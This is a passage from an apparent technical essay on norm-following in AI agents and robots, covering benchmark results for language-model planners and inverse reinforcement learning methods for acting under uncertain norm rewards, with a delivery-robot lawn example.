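| Guidance added to the instruction | Norm followed | Goal reached and norm followed |
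|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 20.3% |
| A broad reminder, such as to follow traffic rules | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| The exact rule | 63.8% | 50.6% |

The planners could often follow a rule that they didn't think of by themselves. When the task was to clean a floor with a mop, they reached the goal in 62.7% of trials but never put the mop back. When given the exact rule, they put it back in half of trials.

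The models' main problem was inattention to the scene. A plain description of the relevant objects, with no rule in it, raised Gemini 3 Pro's compliance from 21.6% to 67.1%. Five general norms retrieved from a library of over 150,000 raised it only to 24.5%.

Reporting the scores separately also shows trade-offs that the norm score or the joint score alone would hide. In one task, the planner has to ask for directions without interrupting a conversation. With the exact rule, compliance rose from 68.7% to 92.7%, but joint success fell from 56.0% to 42.7%, perhaps because some planners then asked nobody.

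NormAct doesn't completely separate norms from task goals. In five of the eleven tasks, compliance and joint success are identical at every level of guidance, so no planner followed the norm without also reaching the goal. That may be unavoidable for some norms, since a planner can't return a mop it hasn't used, but it means the norm score in those tasks partly measures competence. The norms are also familiar, so NormAct tests whether a model applies them, not whether it can learn a local rule.

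Li and colleagues test the learning in NormGym. They place the entrances and goals so that the direct route always breaks the hidden rule, because otherwise a newcomer could comply by luck. An agent that never moves breaks no rule, so the main score counts only episodes in which the newcomer finishes the task without breaking any rule.

| Newcomer | Task success | Task finished without a breach |
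|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.7% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.3% | 44.0% |
| Planning program that ignores the rule | 100% | 0% |
| Planning program that knows the rule | 100% | 100% |

If ranked by task success alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro would place above GPT-5.6 Sol, and the program that ignores the rule would tie with the one that obeys it. Claude Opus 5 dropped only to 51.3% on layouts the newcomers hadn't seen, so what it learned about a rule mostly carried over.

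A model can pass a test of one component and still fail to behave well in a community. Li and colleagues also tried to train the skill into a small open model. One training scheme raised its accuracy at judging whether someone else's move broke a rule from 53.4% to 79.9%, but left it at 0% in the full test. The best of the four schemes, which combined judging moves with choosing them, reached 13.7% in the full test.

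Neither score reveals superfluous rules. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the rules that Claude Opus 5 had written down by the end of its learning period, and 43% were neither stated in nor implied by the true norm. In one case, Claude had correctly learned the shape of a queue but added areas to avoid and a particular route to the exit. A learner can follow such extra rules and still achieve the goal and obey the norm. The same is true of the courier's old habit, since a robot that keeps left after the bend still delivers every parcel without bothering anyone. To detect the habit, the firm also has to record how long the delivery took, as Li and colleagues do with the length of the newcomer's path.

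## Acting when several norm rewards fit

Several norm rewards may still fit the courier's record after these tests, and the robot has to act anyway. An engineer could keep all of these rewards and choose an action that does acceptably across them. If the software picked just one, the robot's behaviour would depend on which reward the algorithm happened to return.

### Two penalties and one table

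We can't distinguish penalty A, 3 for stepping onto the lawn, from penalty B, 3 for stepping off it, by watching ordinary deliveries. Suppose the job can again end at a table on the lawn, this time two minutes from the gate, so ending there saves two minutes over taking the right path to the door. If we ignore the lean to the left and score the walk to the door as 0, using the table is worth 2 − 3 = −1 under A and 2 − 0 = +2 under B.

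| Option | Under A | Under B | Average | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the table | −1 | +2 | +0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| Walk to the door | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If B is right, a robot that walks to the door misses out on 2, which is its regret.

A robot that maximises its average value uses the table. So does one that follows *minimax regret*, which means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. A robot that maximises its worst value goes to the door.

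If the table saves m minutes instead of 2, using it is worth m − 3 under A and m under B. The average and minimax regret both favour using the table when m is above 1.5. The best worst case favours it only when m is above 3, where using the table is better under both penalties.

### What each rule assumes about a breach

The average depends on how likely each candidate is. With equal weights the robot uses the table, but if the firm thinks A is more than twice as likely as B, the average falls below zero and the robot goes to the door. The choice of which candidates to list can also set the weights unintentionally. If an observer lists three versions of the norm against trampled grass and one of the norm against mud, and weights all four equally, A gets a probability of 75%.

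Minimax regret needs no probabilities and depends only on the extreme candidates. But it treats a needless two-minute walk as twice as bad as a net loss of 1 from annoying the residents. Anyone who thinks a robot should accept some wasted time to avoid offending people would rank these the other way round.

Choosing the option with the best worst case is cautious in that way, but the choice depends on where each reward's zero is set. Suppose the observer subtracts 2 from the value of both options under B. This never changes what a courier does at the gate, so no demonstration could rule it out. The table is now worth 0 under B and the door −2. The worst values are then −1 for the table and −2 for the door, so the cautious robot uses the table. Regret doesn't change, because it compares options only within one reward. The cautious rule therefore makes sense only if walking to the door is a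 natural baseline under every candidate, as it probably is here, since nobody objects to it.

All three rules also use 3 as the penalty for a breach. That number measures what the courier will give up to avoid the lawn, which may be less than the harm to the residents. If the correct penalty were above 4 minutes, the robot would also go to the door under the average and minimax regret rules. The courier's lawn penalty is 2 + 1.10 × temperature, so it would exceed 4 if her temperature were above 1.82. If one candidate is an absolute ban, all three rules keep the robot off the grass, however unlikely that candidate is. The firm therefore has to decide which candidates to include before it applies any rule.

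### Bounding the error

Lazzati and Metelli work out the robust approach in general. They call the set of rewards that fit the evidence the *feasible set*, and choose

the x that minimises the largest loss(r, x) over all r in the feasible set

Here x is whatever the user has to choose, and the loss measures how badly x turns out if r is the true reward. When x is a policy for a new environment, the loss is regret, so the rule is minimax regret. This differs from maximising the worst-case return, although people describe both as robust.

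The smallest achievable worst loss measures how uninformative the evidence is for the intended use. For the table, it is 1 if the robot must settle on one option. The test by Skalse and colleagues, which requires every fitting reward to give the same answer, would show only that A and B give different answers. A firm that can accept a possible loss of 1 per delivery can deploy the robot.

Randomising can lower the bound. A robot that uses the table on two deliveries in three has an expected regret of 2/3 under either penalty. This is a poor way to treat residents who mind, since they would still find a robot on their lawn most days. Lazzati and Metelli's example of mixing seems to contain a mistake. Action 1 earns 1 under one reward and 1 − Δ under the other, while action 2 earns 0 and 1. They recommend playing the two actions equally often. With Δ = 0.1, the worst regret is 0.5 for that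 mixture and 0.1 for action 1 alone. The best mixture plays action 2 about 9% of the time and lowers the worst regret to 0.09.

Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, answers a narrower question, which is how much better one policy is than another under the hidden reward. It has three steps:

1. Estimate from recorded trips how often each policy visits each state and takes each action.
2. Turn every piece of evidence into a constraint on the reward, and find the largest and smallest difference between the two policies that the constraints allow.
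3. Report the midpoint, with half the gap as the largest possible error.

The evidence can be demonstrations known to be within a certain margin of optimal, or comparisons between trips or policies. The constraints it imposes are convex, so a gradient method can find the true extremes rather than just local ones. For the table and the door, the difference lies between −1 and +2. Using the midpoint, +0.5, limits the error to 1.5, whereas picking A or B arbitrarily could give an error of 3.

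Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with enough data, the algorithm's error exceeds the unavoidable error by at most a chosen ε, with high probability. The number of recorded trips needed grows in proportion to the number of states and actions, to 1/ε² and to the fifth power of the trip's length. They also assume that some reward satisfies every constraint with some margin.

In their one experiment, a simulated person called Alice moves along a three-lane road past balls, squares and triangles, which are worth 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to her. The learner has six pieces of evidence and must estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true answer is 0.39. The rewards that fit the evidence give answers from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL reports 0.2, which could be off by up to 0.82. Picking one of those rewards arbitrarily could give an error of up to 1.64. Because the range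 includes zero, the learner can't tell which way of steering Alice prefers. The learner also had the exact policies and dynamics, so the experiment doesn't show how many trips a firm would need to record.

### Planning with the average reward

To minimise average regret, the robot needs only one reward, the *centroid*, which is the average of all the rewards in the set. For any policy,

average regret = average of the best possible totals − the policy's total under the average reward

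The first term is the same for every policy, so the best policy on average is the one with the highest reward under the centroid. For A and B with equal weights, the centroid's penalty is 1.5 for stepping on and 1.5 for stepping off. Using the table gives a net reward of 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, as in the table above.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, prove this for any weighting of the rewards, even when the new job has a cost limit. The hard part is deciding which rewards to average. The courier's record also fits a penalty of 103 for stepping onto the lawn with a bonus of 100 for stepping off, or a bonus of 100 for stepping on with a penalty of 103 for stepping off. Without a limit on the rewards, they have no average, and the largest regret of every option is infinite. Allowing only penalties is a reasonable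 limit for a norm about the lawn. Each penalty then lies between 0 and 3, and A and B are the two extremes.

For rewards in general, a common approach is to let each reward value range from −1 to 1, with all combinations equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli show that this favours some behaviours. In one environment with two states and two actions, one of the four fixed policies is best for only about a sixth of the rewards when future rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. They instead limit how large the values of states may be and how far an action may fall short of the best one, which gives every policy an equal share of the rewards.

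Under the softmax model, the average is then temperature × log policy. The fitting rewards differ only by shaping, which averages to zero because the limit treats positive and negative shaping alike. To estimate the log policy, an algorithm calculates how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state, raises very small shares to a minimum to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, and takes logarithms.

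If the model of the demonstrator is right, planning with this centroid is optimal under the true reward in the original environment. The bound on the number of trips needed to estimate the centroid is loose. With 10 states, 4 actions, no action or state rarer than one in ten, an accuracy of 0.1 and 95% confidence, it requires about 10 million trips, though tens of thousands would probably be enough based on ordinary sampling error.

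This centroid is a bad choice for an observer who knows the task reward R. It is the same reward we got by treating the courier as short-sighted, and it has no penalty for time spent after the gate. In the garden with the table, it assigns −2.30 to stepping onto the lawn, −1.20 to the right path and −0.51 to the left. The robot would go left even if a new fence made that path half an hour long. The centroid averages over every way of shaping the reward, which removes the time penalty that the observer already knew. The observer should hold R fixed and average only over the norm rewards.

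Lazzati and Metelli's simulations are consistent with this. They moved a demonstrated behaviour from one 10-by-10 grid to another in which the arrow actions had the opposite effects, and the resulting policies largely replayed the demonstrator's actions. They show pictures of these policies but no scores. They acknowledge earlier findings that this reward can fail in a new environment, but defend it as the best choice on average for someone with no other information.

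### When the new job has its own units

Lazzati and Metelli drop the temperature from their final formula, which is safe when the robot plans with this reward alone. It isn't safe when an engineer adds a norm reward N, learned on one job, to the task reward R′ of another:

total reward = R′ + w × N

The weight w converts N's units into those of R′. Suppose the reward for the firm's breakfast round is in pence and covers spilled trays and cold toast, and that a minute of walking was worth 40 pence to the courier. Then w is 40, and the lawn penalty of 3.10 minutes becomes 124 pence. If an engineer added the two rewards with w = 1, the penalty would be only 3.10 pence, and the robot would cross the lawn to save 4 pence.

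The courier's temperature matters too, because the lawn penalty in minutes depends on it. If the observer knows only that the temperature is between 0.5 and 2, the penalty could be anything from 102 to 168 pence. All the rewards in this range fit, and the minimax-regret switching point is halfway, at 135 pence.

A few demonstrations of the new job can make the conversion unnecessary. Under the softmax rule, someone who crosses the lawn half the time values the two routes equally, whatever their temperature. So if the courier crosses half the time while carrying trays when crossing saves 130 pence, the penalty for crossing with trays is 130 pence.

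One multiplier also assumes that a step on the grass matters as much in the new job as in the old one. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) give the example of a robot arm in a kitchen, which can pass right over the stove when it is off but should keep its distance when it is hot. The person's preference for safety over speed is the same in both cases, but distance matters more when the stove is hot. The method therefore keeps the weights fixed and learns *calibrated features*, whose values depend on the situation. On the lawn, a heavy tracked robot might count as several pairs of shoes, with the same penalty per pair.

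To learn these adjustments, the robot shows a person two situations and asks in which of them it respects one feature better, or whether they are equal. In tests with simulated users and a simulated robot arm, the method needed about a tenth as many preference questions as the baselines to learn equally accurate rewards. These tests favour the method because the simulated users' preferences were weighted sums of calibrated features, as the method assumes. In a separate study, 12 people were able to teach the robot their own preferences, which differed from person to person.

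### When to ask a person

Asking a resident takes time, so it is never the best option for a robot that already knows the norm, but it can be for a robot that doesn't. Lazzati and Metelli's robustness paper has an example with the same structure. One action earns 1 under the first reward and 0 under the second, another earns the reverse, and a third earns 0.5 under both. The third action is not the best under either reward, but it has the smallest worst-case regret.

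With A and B equally likely, a robot that uses the table has an expected regret of 0.5 minutes per delivery. A clear answer removes all of this regret, so asking is worthwhile for one delivery if it takes less than half a minute. If the customer expects 20 parcels there, asking once is worth up to 10 minutes. Under minimax regret, a robot that has to settle on one option should ask for a single delivery whenever that takes less than 1 minute. A robot that maximises its worst-case outcome should never ask, because walking to the door already guarantees 0 and a question can only lower that.

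The best question is one that the candidates answer differently, in a way that changes what the robot should do.

| Would you mind if the robot... | Under A | Under B | Expected regret removed per delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| crossed the lawn from the gate to the door? | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| left a parcel on the table on the lawn? | Yes | No | 0.5 |
| carried tools from the shed on the lawn to the door? | No | Yes | 0.5 |

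The question about the shed is as useful as the one about the table, even if the robot never goes to the shed. But asking whether wet grass is worse than dry grass is useless if the robot would stay off both, even if the candidate rewards differ greatly on the answer. Questions are most useful when the choice is close. If the table saves more than 3 minutes, a clear answer removes no regret.

Lazzati and Metelli propose asking the question that most reduces the worst-case loss, assuming the least helpful answer. Their rule ignores the burden of asking, and it works badly with people because a resident can always say "I'm not sure". That answer doesn't reduce the loss, so every question scores zero. Averaging over the likely answers is more practical. If a resident's answer is wrong one time in five, the expected regret after asking is 0.3 minutes, so the question is worth 0.2 minutes per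 delivery instead of 0.5.

The robot could also use the table and wait for complaints, as in learning from mistakes over many tasks. If A is right and residents object to three breaches in ten, the robot would make 3.3 breaches on average by the first complaint, at a net loss of 1 minute each. Since A has a 50% chance of being right, the expected loss is about 1.7 minutes, and asking first is better if it takes less time than that. This comparison works for footprints, which grow out, but not for serious breaches such as entering a bedroom, where the robot should ask first even if that takes much longer.
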